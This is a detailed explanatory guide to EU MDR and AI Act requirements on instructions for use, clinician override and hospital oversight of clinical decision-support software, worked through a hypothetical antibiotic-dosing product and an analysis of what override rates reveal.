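The instructions for use should state that clinicians decide on the treatment, and explain when the software is likely to be wrong and how to reject or undo its suggestions. The MDR already requires most of this information, although it never mentions override. From 2 August 2028, the AI Act will also require manufacturers to describe the human oversight measures in the instructions. This information will not help if the software makes override difficult, or if the important parts appear only in a manual that clinicians don't read.

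### Two uses of the same document

The instructions help define the device's intended purpose, which has legal effects. When the manufacturer of the antibiotic software writes that a doctor decides on every dose, that sentence helps place the product in decision-support mode, which affects its risk class and the evidence it needs. It also limits how the hospital may use the software. The hospital would exceed those limits if it had the prescribing system sign suggestions automatically.

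The instructions also cover proper use and precautions for the doctor using the software. The manufacturer knows that some suggestions will be wrong, so proper use includes rejecting them. The manual should therefore explain how to reject a suggested dose as well as how to accept one, because rejecting a wrong dose protects the patient.

A statement such as "The physician remains responsible for all treatment decisions" helps to define the product but gives a doctor no guidance on when to distrust a dose. Manufacturers have an incentive to focus on such statements because a notified body reads the instructions before any doctor does.

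### What Section 23 of the MDR requires

Section 23 of Annex I to the European Union's MDR contains a long list of what instructions must cover. Much of it concerns sterile packaging, implants and the like. These are the entries that matter most for override:

| Required content | Example for the antibiotic software |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose, contra-indications, patient groups and intended users | Suggests doses for adult inpatients; not for patients on dialysis; for doctors who may prescribe the drug |
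| Performance, and any specifications the user needs | How often suggested doses are wrong, and for which patients |
| Residual risks | The dose may be too high if kidney function has worsened since the last blood test |
| Special training or qualifications | A short course before a doctor first uses the software |
| How to verify correct installation | Type 500 mg and check that the prescribing system receives 500 mg |
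| Restrictions on combining the device with other equipment | Which prescribing systems the manufacturer has tested |
| Measures to take if the device malfunctions or its performance changes | What to do when laboratory values stop arriving |
| A notice about reporting serious incidents | Whom to contact at the manufacturer and the national authority |

None of these entries mentions disregarding, overriding or reversing an output. But if a doctor has to reject a wrong dose to prevent harm, rejecting it is a measure to be taken, and the manufacturer has to explain it. This argument is simpler than the one for the override function itself, which depends partly on estimates in the risk file.

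Any residual risk that the manufacturer has to communicate must appear in the instructions as a limitation, contra-indication, precaution or warning. A reviewer can therefore compare the risk file with the instructions. If the manufacturer assumes in the file that doctors will catch half of the wrong doses, it should at least tell them in the instructions that wrong doses occur and what causes them.

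The MDR also requires language that the intended user readily understands. A ward doctor needs "The predicted range may be too narrow when kidney function is changing" rather than "Predictive intervals may be miscalibrated under non-stationary renal clearance." The member state where the manufacturer sells the device decides which official language or languages the instructions must use. A translator should quote each button's name exactly as it appears on the screen, because a doctor looking for a button called "Reject" may not recognise it under another name.

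These requirements also apply to hospitals that build their own software, because the in-house exemption does not cover Annex I. A university hospital that has written its own dosing program should therefore explain the program's limits to its doctors, including those who joined after the developers left. The hospital may declare that it does not fully meet a requirement, but it must publish a reasoned justification.

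### What Article 13 of the AI Act adds

The European Commission's *Article 13* gives the current text of the AI Act's provision on transparency, which applies to the same high-risk systems as Article 14. The MDR already requires much of what it lists for the instructions, such as the intended purpose and foreseeable risks. Other entries are more specific than anything in Section 23. The manufacturer must state the accuracy it has tested and the circumstances that may affect it. Where appropriate, it must also describe how the system performs for particular groups of people and what input data it needs. The instructions must also cover any changes to the model that the manufacturer has planned.

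Point (d) of Article 13(3) requires the instructions to describe the human oversight measures under Article 14, including those the hospital has to carry out, such as a pharmacist's check of doses for patients with unstable kidney function. If the manufacturer relies on that check in its risk file but leaves it out of the instructions, the hospital has no reason to assign a pharmacist to it.

A manufacturer could read point (d) narrowly and write "The system includes an editable dose field and a stop function." That sentence lists the measures but doesn't explain how a doctor finds or uses them. The narrow reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the article, which requires relevant, comprehensible information that helps people interpret the output and use it appropriately.

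The two laws also require information for different readers. Section 23 of the MDR is mainly concerned with the user, here the doctor, and Article 13 of the AI Act with the deployer, here the hospital. The joint FAQ from the Medical Device Coordination Group and the Artificial Intelligence Board strongly encourages manufacturers to integrate the AI Act's documentation into what they already produce under the MDR. One set of instructions can serve both readers, but it should have separate parts for them, so that a doctor can find out how to cancel an infusion without searching through the server requirements that the IT department needs.

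Article 13 requires information to be both "concise" and "complete", but these requirements conflict because a complete account of a model's weaknesses could run to fifty pages. The article gives no guidance on how to balance them, partly because it has to cover every kind of high-risk AI. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, calls the Act's broad scope a central challenge to implementing it and treats several questions about Article 13 as open.

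Recital 72 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, recommends that instructions for use include, where appropriate, examples of a system's limitations and of its intended and precluded uses. For dosing software, one short case could replace a page of general description, and a doctor will probably remember it longer than a paragraph on data latency: "The last creatinine value, from 07:10, was normal. The patient has passed very little urine since noon. The software still suggests 750 mg because it has no newer value."

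### Devices that may go without instructions

Under Section 23.1(d) of the MDR, a class I or class IIa device doesn't need instructions if people can use it safely without them. The antibiotic software can't rely on this exception because it is in class IIb or III, but other decision-support software might. For example, the Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance describes a program that ranks chemotherapy options for patients with a BRCA mutation. That program is in class IIa, so its manufacturer could argue that oncologists can use the ranked list safely without instructions.

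That argument is weak if the list can be wrong in ways the oncologist can't see. The ranking may not account for the patient's heart disease, or may omit a drug that came onto the market after the last update. An oncologist who doesn't know this could follow a bad ranking, so safe use depends on the information. A manufacturer that puts it on the screen instead of in a manual is still providing instructions for use, because on-screen text that explains the purpose and the precautions fits the MDR's definition.

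When the exception allows a manufacturer to leave out the instructions for use, Section 4 of Annex I still requires it to inform users of any residual risks. Every device must also come with the safety and performance information relevant to the user.

Article 13 of the AI Act has no such exception. It requires instructions for every high-risk system, and AI devices in class IIa are high-risk. The MDR's exception remains, but both laws apply, so manufacturers of these devices will no longer benefit from it after 2 August 2028. The exception will still matter for class IIa software without AI, for class I software (unless its use makes it high-risk for another reason), and for older AI products that stay on the market without a significant change in design.

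The proposed revision of the MDR could widen the exception again. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* lists relaxed classification rules for certain devices among the features that commentators have emphasised. If software moves from class IIb to class IIa, its manufacturer can try to argue that it is safe without instructions. If the legislature also exempts medical devices from Article 13, as the Commission proposes, nothing in the AI Act would prevent the manufacturer from omitting them. The notified body would then have to ask how the doctor would know when the software fails.

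### Why instructions cannot repair a bad design

A manufacturer can describe override accurately in the instructions for use even when the software's design obstructs it. For example, it might document, with screenshots, that a doctor can change the suggested dose only by closing the suggestion, opening another module and entering the patient's number again.

The manufacturer can't justify this design by pointing to the instructions, because the MDR ranks information last among risk controls. The AI Act leads to the same result, because Article 13(1) requires a design transparent enough for people to interpret the output, and the European Commission's text of Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. The instructions describe these features but do not replace them.

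This order also has a practical reason. A doctor may read the instructions once, in the first week of the job, and meet the wrong dose during a night shift eight months later, whereas the dose field is there every time the doctor uses the software.

Manufacturers can use the draft instructions to find faults in the product. If it takes a page to explain how to reject a suggestion but only a line to explain how to accept it, the technical writer should ask the designers to make rejection simpler.

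Instructions can also demand too much. An example is "Always calculate the dose independently before accepting it." If the calculation takes six minutes, a doctor with thirty patients would need three extra hours per shift. Doctors will not do this, and the manufacturer can easily foresee that. A doctor who did would get little benefit from the software, which is hard to reconcile with the clinical benefits that the manufacturer must state in the same document. A manufacturer that relies on such an instruction shifts the risk to the doctor on paper without reducing the risk to the patient.

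### Model wording for the antibiotic software

Many manufacturers would use a disclaimer such as "For decision support only. Does not replace clinical judgement." The table shows what more useful wording might look like for a hypothetical product. The wording is not approved text, and the test results are invented.

| Subject | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Who decides | This software suggests a dose. The prescribing doctor decides on the dose. The pharmacy and the infusion pump receive nothing until the doctor has signed the order. Do not set the prescribing system to sign orders automatically. |
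| When not to use it | Do not use the software for patients on dialysis or under 18. It does not recognise every dialysis patient from the record. |
| When it may be wrong | The dose may be too high if kidney function has worsened since the last creatinine test, even if that value was normal. The dose may be too high or too low if the recorded body weight is wrong. The predicted range does not reflect either problem. In tests, 1 suggestion in 100 was outside the range that specialists accepted. When kidney function was changing quickly, it was about 1 in 16. |
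| What to check | Look at the time of the creatinine value. If the patient has deteriorated since then, request a new test. Do not delay urgent treatment while you wait; use the hospital's dosing table. |
| How to reject a suggestion | To keep the present order, choose "Keep current order". To prescribe another dose, enter it and sign. You do not have to give a reason. If the patient has no antibiotic order yet, rejecting the suggestion does not create one. |
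| How to reverse an order | Choose "Cancel remaining doses". Until the screen shows "Cancellation confirmed", assume that the patient may still receive the drug. If the infusion has started, call the ward. Cancelling does not remove drug that the patient has already received. |
| If the software is unavailable | Prescribe with the ordinary order form and the hospital's dosing table. Signed orders remain valid. After a restart, the software makes no suggestion for a patient until it has the doses given in the meantime. |
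| How to report a fault | Send us the number shown below the suggestion, even if you noticed the error and nobody was harmed. Report any serious incident to us and to the national authority. |

The label "for decision support only" does not specify what happens if the doctor does nothing. A manufacturer could put it on software that sends an order unless the doctor objects within half an hour. Under the model wording, the manufacturer commits that no order will be sent before it is signed, which the hospital can test on the day of installation. The wording also rules out the setting that would let unsigned orders through.

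The disclaimer lists no exclusions, so it gives a doctor no reason to treat a dialysis patient differently. Ideally, the software detects dialysis from the patient's record and makes no suggestion. The written exclusion covers cases the software misses, such as a patient who arrived from another hospital an hour ago.

Instructions that say only that the software "does not replace clinical judgement" rely on the doctor already knowing when judgement is needed. The model wording names two such cases, worsening kidney function and a wrong body weight, and gives a separate error rate for patients whose kidney function is changing quickly. This separate rate matters more than the overall one. Suppose the manufacturer tested the software on 5,000 patients and 50 suggestions were wrong, or 1 in 100. Of those patients, 500 had rapidly changing kidney function, and they accounted for 32 of the 50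 errors. Their error rate is about 1 in 16, compared with 1 in 250 for everyone else. A doctor who knows only the overall rate will not know to look for errors mainly in this group.

Doctors can infer from the disclaimer that they are free to reject a suggestion, but not what happens when they do. Someone who dismisses a suggested dose for a patient with sepsis may believe that an older order is still running when there has never been one. A doctor may also take "cancel" to mean that the drug is no longer on its way. The instructions for use can explain each of these consequences in a sentence.

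The disclaimer also doesn't cover failures. A doctor whose screen has gone blank needs to know whether that morning's orders still stand. After the restart, staff need to know why the software makes no suggestion for half the ward, or they may mistakenly report it as a fault.

The MDR's terms in the last row are broader than they sound. A serious incident includes one that "might have led" to death or a serious deterioration in health, so a dangerous dose that a doctor caught in time can count. It is less clear whether a single wrong prediction is an incident at all. The definition requires something like a malfunction or a deterioration in performance, and a manufacturer could argue that an error within the published rate is neither. Doctors should not have to settle this on the ward, and asking them to report every suspected fault leaves the assessment to the manufacturer, which has the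 data to make it.

Adding warnings does not necessarily improve the instructions. A cautious manufacturer could exclude patients with unstable kidneys, patients with sepsis, very heavy patients and anyone over 80. Each exclusion might be defensible, but together they could cover most of the people on an intensive care ward. The hospital would then either leave the software switched off or use it on excluded patients every day. The manufacturer can foresee the second outcome, so it would have to control that risk and could not rely on the exclusions alone.

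### When manual, screen and brochure disagree

Article 7 of the EU MDR prohibits any text, name, trademark or picture in a device's labelling, instructions or advertising that may mislead a user or patient about its intended purpose, safety or performance. A manufacturer breaches the article by claiming functions the device lacks, creating a false impression of its properties, failing to mention a likely risk, or suggesting uses outside the assessed purpose.

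Suppose the antibiotic software is called "AutoDose", and its brochure shows a doctor drinking coffee above the words "Dosing takes care of itself". The instructions correctly state that the doctor decides on each dose. The manufacturer can't rely on these more detailed instructions to correct the brochure, because Article 7 applies to advertising directly, and it is enough that a claim may mislead. A hospital's purchasing committee sees the brochure months before anyone sees the instructions. In that time, it may plan the night shift on the assumption that the software needs no attention.

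What salespeople say also counts, because the MDR's definition of intended purpose includes promotional or sales "statements". A salesperson who assures a hospital that it can safely switch on automatic signing is therefore making a claim about what the device is for. That claim may breach Article 7, and it leaves the manufacturer with a stated use for which it has no evidence. Training sales staff on the product's limits costs less than dealing with either problem.

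Contradictions between the instructions and the screen are more dangerous for patients. If the instructions tell doctors to check the age of the creatinine value but the screen doesn't show it, they can't do so without leaving the program. If the instructions warn that a dose may be wrong but the screen shows a green tick beside every dose, doctors will believe the tick. The MDR's definition of a label includes written or graphic information on the device. This can naturally be read to cover the software's screen, which would make the tick a claim by the manufacturer too.

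The MDR does not give the instructions priority over the screen or the brochure, so a court or authority would have to consider all of them together. The MDR also treats "any inadequacy in the information supplied by the manufacturer" as an incident, along with use errors caused by a device's ergonomic features. A manufacturer therefore can't dismiss reports that doctors misread the green tick as user mistakes.

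When the instructions contradict the screens or the sales material, the manufacturer should correct whichever statement is wrong. Adding another caveat to the manual does not remove the tick from the screen. Some contradictions only appear later, when an update moves a button or a new model handles a group of patients differently, so the manufacturer should compare the screens, the instructions and the current sales material as part of each release.

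### Electronic instructions

Manufacturers can deliver these instructions inside the software. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/2226* (2021) sets the conditions and has allowed this for medical device software from the start. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1234* (2025) later extended electronic instructions to all devices for professional users, after a 2024 survey in which health professionals clearly preferred them to paper. If a manufacturer can foresee that lay people will also use a professional device, as might happen with a dosing app for anticoagulants, it must provide those users' instructions on paper.

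The manufacturer has to show in a documented risk assessment that electronic instructions are at least as safe as paper ones before it drops the paper version. The assessment covers the users' experience, the place of use, foreseeable emergencies and loss of the internet connection, among other things. It must also cover what happens if the instructions are stored inside the software and the software fails. This item matters most for override, because clinicians need the page on prescribing without the software when the software has failed.

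The regulation entitles users to a free paper copy of the instructions, but the manufacturer may take up to seven days to supply it, which is too slow for a doctor whose screen has just gone blank. Manufacturers must also give information on foreseeable medical emergencies on the device or in a leaflet. For the antibiotic software, a printed card at the nurses' station with the steps for manual prescribing would be a sensible way to do this.

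Other conditions affect how doctors find and trust the information:

- The manufacturer must indicate where users get access to the software, such as the login screen, that the instructions are electronic. It must also explain how to open them.
- The instructions have to be complete as text. A video on how to cancel an order can supplement the written steps but not replace them.
- The manufacturer must mark revisions clearly and inform every user of a revision that was necessary for safety.
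- For devices without an expiry date, which will normally include software, the instructions must remain available for 15 years after the last sale.

The duty to inform "each user" covers every doctor who uses the software, because the user under the MDR is the individual doctor and not the hospital. An email to the hospital's purchasing department doesn't reach a doctor on the night shift. If the manufacturer discovers that the software overestimates doses for very heavy patients, a short notice at the next login would reach everyone who prescribes with it. The long retention period helps after an injury, because the manufacturer must provide obsolete versions of the instructions on request, and the patient's lawyer can find out which warnings were in the version that applied on the day.

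### If clinicians do not read the instructions

One objection to putting this much effort into the instructions for use is that clinicians rarely read them. This is plausible, because a doctor starting a rotation has patients to see, and a ward may use dozens of devices, each with its own manual. The Commission's survey doesn't refute the objection, because people who prefer electronic manuals to paper ones may still not read either.

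The content of the instructions still matters because the hospital's pharmacists, IT staff and trainers are more likely than individual doctors to read them closely. These staff decide how the software connects to the prescribing system and what new doctors learn about it. The ban on automatic signing is addressed to them, and if the instructions omit it, individual doctors can't make up for the omission by being careful.

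The manufacturer has to put the key content where the doctor will see it while using the software. Section 23 supports this by requiring a medium, format and location that suit the device and its users, and by requiring the label to carry warnings that need the user's immediate attention. The joint FAQ also refers to information in the instructions "or user interface". The age of the creatinine value belongs next to the suggested dose. The reminder that cancelling does not remove the drug belongs next to the cancel button, where the doctor can still act on it. Error rates for different groups of patients can stay in the full instructions, with the one or two most important figures repeated in the training course.

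The screen has limited room, though. If the manufacturer moves all twenty warnings there, doctors will dismiss them together, including the one about kidney function. A reasonable test for each warning is whether it would change what the doctor does for this patient now. "Not for patients under 18" passes only if the patient is under 18, and the software should then withhold the dose and explain why.

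Training reaches people who never open the manual, but it misses some users. Under Section 23, the manufacturer must state in the instructions any special training that the device requires. If the risk file depends on doctors being trained, "training is recommended" is too weak, because a hospital may reasonably skip a recommendation. Even a firm requirement will not cover a locum who arrives on Saturday evening and gets a five-minute introduction from a colleague, so the software must be safe for a doctor who has only the information on the screen.

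The manufacturer can test how much its instructions contribute. The rules on electronic instructions already require evidence that the instructions are well designed and work properly. A simple test would give doctors a situation, such as an infusion that has started at the wrong dose, and measure whether they find the right page and how long they take. The usability test with wrong doses should instead use doctors who have had only the introduction a ward would really give them, because few hospitals have doctors who have studied the manual for an hour.

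## What must hospitals do, and what do override records show?

Hospitals decide whether clinicians have the time, training and authority to reject what decision-support software suggests. From 2 August 2028, Article 26 of the AI Act will make much of this a legal duty, and a weaker duty on AI training already applies. Override records can help hospitals and manufacturers find faults, but the share of suggestions that clinicians override does not show whether they rejected the right ones.

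### What Article 26 requires

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires a hospital to take technical and organisational measures to use a high-risk AI system in line with its instructions. For the antibiotic software, that includes leaving automatic signing switched off. A doctor can reject a suggestion and still be following the instructions, for example if those instructions are to distrust a suggested dose when kidney function is changing.

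The hospital must assign oversight to people who have the necessary "competence, training and authority" and support. For dosing software, this means the prescribing doctors, including the most junior one on the night shift. That doctor has authority only if they can prescribe 500 mg instead of the recommended 750 mg without first calling a consultant.

Article 26 does not define "support", but the term would naturally include enough time to check a dose and someone to ask about it. Paragraph 3 preserves a hospital's freedom to organise its own resources, including its staff, for the purpose of carrying out the manufacturer's oversight measures. A hospital would therefore struggle to use that paragraph to defend a rota that leaves nobody able to carry out those measures.

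The hospital must ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It controls how quickly laboratory results reach the software and whether nurses weigh patients or estimate their weight. A wrong weight can produce a wrong but plausible dose that the doctor is unlikely to notice, so buying more scales might prevent more harm than adding another warning.

The hospital also has to monitor the system as the instructions describe and, where relevant, inform the manufacturer. If it has reason to think that the software may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the manufacturer or distributor and the authority without undue delay. The AI Act takes its definition of such a risk from product safety law, which covers danger beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the intended purpose. One wrong dose will not usually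 meet that definition, but a rise from 1 wrong suggestion in 100 to 1 in 20 probably would.

Hospitals must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Six months is short for override records, since a patient generally has three years to sue the manufacturer. A doctor may also need the log to show what was on the screen. If the manufacturer stores the logs on its servers, the hospital should secure access to them in the contract.

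Before introducing a high-risk system at the workplace, the hospital must inform staff and their representatives that they will be "subject to" its use. It is debatable whether this duty covers a doctor who merely consults a dosing program. It applies much more clearly if the hospital also uses the software to compare doctors' prescribing. The separate duty to inform patients covers only the uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage, so Article 26 will not require a hospital to tell patients that software suggested their antibiotic dose.

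### Which duties apply now

Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* gives two starting dates for these duties, depending on why a system is high-risk. Other duties already apply.

| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Careful treatment under national law | Doctors and hospitals | Now |
| Measures to support AI literacy | Hospitals and manufacturers | Now |
| Post-market surveillance and incident reports under the MDR | Manufacturers | Now |
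| Review of experience with software built in-house | Hospitals that build it | Now |
| Article 26, for uses listed in Annex III | Hospitals | From 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26, for AI devices that need a notified body | Hospitals | From 2 August 2028 |

A hospital's duties also depend on when the software reached the market. In the amended text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the exception for older systems covers "operators", a term that includes deployers. A hospital that still uses a 2027 version of the dosing software in 2029 may therefore have no duties under Article 26 for that product, unless its design has changed significantly. The same hospital could be using a newer program on another ward to which every duty applies. Following one policy for both would be simpler and safer.

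In-house software is generally outside Article 26 too. The Medical Device Coordination Group and the Artificial Intelligence Board have promised further guidance on such devices because of their possible risks. Meanwhile, a hospital using the MDR's in-house exemption must review its experience from clinical use and take any necessary corrective action. A university hospital that built its own dosing program therefore has to check for wrong doses itself, because there is no outside manufacturer to do so.

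The AI literacy duty applies to AI systems of every risk level. It covers employees and anyone else who operates or uses AI on the hospital's behalf, which probably includes agency doctors. The hospital's literacy measures must take into account these people's knowledge and experience, the setting and the patients concerned. Giving radiologists and ward pharmacists the same general lecture would probably not meet this requirement.

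General AI training did not prevent errors in the trial in Pakistan, so hospitals should also teach the known failures of the particular product. For the antibiotic software, a doctor could work through a practice case with an out-of-date creatinine value, change the dose, cancel an order and then prescribe with the software switched off. This might take half an hour, and a locum could do it before their first shift.

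### How local rules can defeat override

A hospital can buy software with an excellent override function and then discourage doctors from overriding. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 dose suggestions are wrong, and that management wants doctors to accept 97%. A doctor who recognised every error would need to override 50 suggestions, but the target allows only 30, so meeting it would mean giving patients at least 20 wrong doses.

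If the software does better than most doctors, needless overrides harm patients, and the hospital is right to want fewer of them. It can review individual overrides and discuss the mistaken ones with the doctors. A numerical target for reducing overrides, however, rewards doctors for agreeing with the software even when the dose is wrong. A minimum override rate would be no better, because doctors could meet it by rejecting correct doses.

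Lack of time has the same effect, even without a written rule. If checking a suggestion takes two minutes, a doctor with 30 patients needs an hour for the checks. A hospital that bought the software to save that hour, and cut staff hours to match, has removed the check that the manufacturer may be relying on in its risk file. Before buying, the hospital should ask how long the check takes and include that time in its staffing plan.

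Other obstacles to overriding are less obvious. A monthly list that ranks doctors by override rate presses those with the highest rates to override less, even if they treat the patients with the least stable kidney function. Requiring a written reason for every override has a similar effect. Hospitals can check for such pressure by asking junior doctors what would happen if they rejected ten suggestions in one night.

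### What the manufacturer must collect

A manufacturer can't learn about these problems from its tests before sale. Performance can also differ between hospitals. Harvey (2026) warns in *Sharp focus* that different data and a different mix of patients can degrade a model, and that the decline can go unnoticed for months.

The MDR requires manufacturers to gather and analyse data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its lifetime. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the surveillance plan must cover user complaints and feedback, serious and non-serious incidents, specialist literature, and public information about similar devices. It must also set indicators and threshold values for reassessing benefits and risks. The manufacturer uses the findings to update the risk file and the instructions, and to identify ways to improve usability.

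None of these provisions mentions override, but the share of wrong doses that doctors catch is an obvious indicator. The catch rate the manufacturer assumed in its risk file can serve as the threshold.

Manufacturers must update a periodic safety report at least once a year for class IIb and III devices, and at least every two years for class IIa devices. The report includes sales, an estimate of the population using the device and, where practicable, how often people use it. These figures help explain changes in the number of complaints. If complaints rise from ten one month to twenty the next, the software may have become worse, or twice as many hospitals may be using it.

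The AI Act will add to this. The Medical Device Coordination Group says the main change is that manufacturers must, where relevant, look for interactions with other AI systems. For example, a hospital might use a second program that estimates kidney function and feeds the result to the dosing software, so a wrong estimate could lead to a wrong dose. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the AI Act's monitoring plan by 2 September 2027.

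Manufacturers depend on hospitals for much of this information. The MDR requires manufacturers to collect data but does not expressly require hospitals to share their override logs. Patient data must also be protected. The purchase contract should specify which records the manufacturer receives and in what form.

### When a wrong dose is reportable

Whether a wrong dose is a serious incident depends on the harm it caused or might have caused, and on whether the device, its design or its information was at fault. *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023, revised 2025), from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), confirms that the harm can be indirect, such as inappropriate treatment based on a device's output. Britain's regulator, the MHRA, considers indirect harm the most probable outcome of serious incidents with software, according to its *Guidance for manufacturers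 on reporting adverse incidents involving software*.

Applied to the antibiotic software, the guidance would probably lead to these results:

| Event | Probable result |
|---|---|
| An update makes the software misread creatinine, and a patient who gets 750 mg suffers kidney damage | Serious incident, which the manufacturer must report |
| The same fault occurs, but the doctor notices and prescribes 500 mg | Also a serious incident if the higher dose might have caused serious harm |
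| An update swaps the "accept" and "reject" buttons, and a doctor accepts a dangerous dose by mistake | Use error due to ergonomic features, reportable if serious harm followed or might have followed |
| A doctor opens the wrong patient's file through inattention, although the screen shows the name clearly | Use error but not an incident; the manufacturer documents it |
| A doctor knowingly uses the software for a dialysis patient, against the instructions | Abnormal use; the manufacturer documents it |
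| A doctor rejects a correct dose and the patient gets worse | Not an incident unless the device or its information contributed |

The MDCG asks manufacturers to consider what might have happened in less fortunate circumstances, for instance if nobody had intervened. A hospital that records successful overrides as "no harm done" therefore withholds a warning that could protect patients elsewhere.

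The guidance does not settle whether a single wrong dose within the manufacturer's declared error rate is an incident. It describes a malfunction or deterioration as a failure to achieve or maintain the intended performance, and the declared rate may not hold for patients like the one involved. A manufacturer that is unsure whether an event is reportable must report it.

A manufacturer might also blame the doctor's inattention. Inattention alone is not an incident, but here the software supplied the wrong dose, and the device need only be a possible contributory cause. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2023-3* (2026) advises manufacturers not to close a case as "user error" before examining the design and foreseeable use. That is sound advice for automation bias, which can look like carelessness in a single case.

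The general deadline is 15 days after the manufacturer becomes aware of the event. It is 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health, and 2 days for a serious public health threat. The period starts when the first employee hears of the event, so a call to the helpdesk counts. The first report can be incomplete. Since May 2026, manufacturers have had to use a new version of the report form (Fimea, *Manufacturers of medical devices must report serious incidents using a new form*, 2026).

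Manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents if it could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks and may lead to unacceptable risks. According to Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*, the pending revision of the MDR would extend the deadline for reporting certain serious incidents from 15 to 30 days and, after the first year, require safety reports for class IIb and III devices only every two years.

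The MDR requires member states to encourage and enable doctors to report serious incidents. It does not oblige doctors to report them, though national law may. From 2028, Article 26 of the AI Act will require hospitals to inform the manufacturer and the authorities immediately of any serious incident they identify. For medical devices, Article 73 of the Act limits what manufacturers must additionally report to breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, because the MDR covers other serious incidents. Article 26 does not repeat that limit, so it is unclear whether the limit also applies to hospitals.

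### Why the same override rate can mean different things

Suppose again that the software makes 1,000 suggestions and 50 are wrong. A clinician rejects 30 of the wrong ones (60%) and 38 of the 950 correct ones (4%), making 68 overrides, or 6.8% of all suggestions. The clinician accepts the other 20 wrong suggestions. If each of the 38 wrongful rejections also leads to a wrong decision, there are 58 wrong decisions in total, compared with 50 if the clinician had accepted every suggestion.

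If the clinician rejects only 2% of the correct suggestions, the total falls to 39. The table adds two clinicians who also override 6.8% of suggestions.

| Clinician | Wrong suggestions rejected | Correct suggestions rejected | Override rate | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 50 |
| A | 30 | 38 | 6.8% | 58 |
| B | 30 | 19 | 4.9% | 39 |
| C | 45 | 23 | 6.8% | 28 |
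| D | 10 | 58 | 6.8% | 98 |

Clinicians A, C and D look identical in a report that gives only the override rate, but D makes more than three times as many wrong decisions as C. On these assumptions, overriding helps only if more than half of the overrides concern wrong suggestions. Fewer than half of A's overrides do (30 of 68).

As the software improves, it becomes harder for clinicians' overrides to prevent more errors than they cause. If 50 of 1,000 suggestions are wrong, a clinician who catches 60% of them breaks even by rejecting about 3.2% of the correct ones. If 10 are wrong, the break-even point is about 0.6%.

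The calculation assumes that every suggestion is clearly right or wrong, and that a clinician who rejects a wrong dose then chooses a right one. But someone who rejects 750 mg may prescribe 900 mg. It also assumes that every wrongful rejection leads to a wrong decision, which is probably too pessimistic, because 700 mg may be as good as 750 mg. If only half of A's wrongful rejections led to wrong decisions, A's total would also be 39.

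The most important assumption is that accepting a wrong dose and rejecting a correct one do equal harm. If accepting a wrong dose does three times as much harm, A's 20 accepted errors and 38 wrongful rejections add up to 98 units of harm, compared with 150 for accepting everything. A's overrides would then protect patients, as they would whenever an accepted error is more than about 1.3 times as harmful as a wrongful rejection. For a drug that can damage the kidneys but also has to control a severe infection, the ratio could be above or below 1.3.

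### Override rates in routine care

The longest record of overrides comes from drug alerts, which warn prescribers about interactions, allergies and doses. Clinicians override an alert when they continue with the prescription despite the warning. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed the early studies in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts.

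Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) then asked whether such overrides were justified. For *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, they analysed 157,483 alerts in US outpatient care, of which prescribers had overridden 52.6%. Reviewers judged about half of the overrides appropriate, but the results differed greatly between types of alert:

| Alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
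|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Dose or drug choice in kidney disease | 78.0% | 12% |

Prescribers overrode the allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. A hospital that looked only at the rates might have switched off both, and patients with kidney disease would have lost a useful warning.

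These alerts mostly came from fixed rules, and doctors saw them so often that they learned to dismiss them. With AI tools that suggest a dose or diagnosis, doctors may instead accept the suggestions too often. They can still be right to override an AI tool frequently, as with the US sepsis model, whose alerts were mostly false.

Recent data on AI tools in routine care also need careful reading. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study done in partnership with OpenAI, covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. A language model checked clinicians' notes and decisions and showed a red warning for possible serious errors. Clinicians had to look at the warning but could keep their decision. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that ended with a red warning still open fell from roughly 35–40% to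 about 20%.

That figure is the closest the study comes to an override rate, but a warning could stay open because the clinician disagreed, ran out of time or did not update the notes. The stronger evidence comes from independent physicians who rated the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. The open warnings alone could not have shown this, since clinicians might have cleared them by following bad advice.

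Override rates from Kenyan primary care or American drug alerts do not establish a normal range for dosing software in a European hospital. The MDR does not require manufacturers to publish override rates, and their periodic safety reports go to notified bodies and authorities.

### What to measure instead

A hospital needs to know what share of wrong suggestions its doctors reject, what share of correct ones they reject, and how much harm follows from each kind of mistake. It can't learn this from the overrides alone, because the wrong suggestions that doctors missed are among the accepted ones. Clinician A accepted 932 suggestions, 20 of which were wrong. A random sample of 100 accepted suggestions would contain about two of these errors, and a sample of 500 about eleven.

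Specialists should judge each sampled suggestion using only the information available at the time, without knowing whether the doctor accepted it or what happened to the patient. The hospital can find more errors with less work by sampling patients with changing kidney function more often, as long as it corrects for this when calculating overall rates. The reviewers should also record the dose the patient actually received, because a doctor who rejects a suggestion may not prescribe a better dose.

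The raw override rate can still warn a hospital of a problem. If it jumps from 5% to 15% in the week after the laboratory changes its equipment, someone should look at the suggestions that day. A slow fall is harder to interpret, because the model may have improved or the doctors may have stopped checking. The hospital can find out which only by reviewing the accepted doses.
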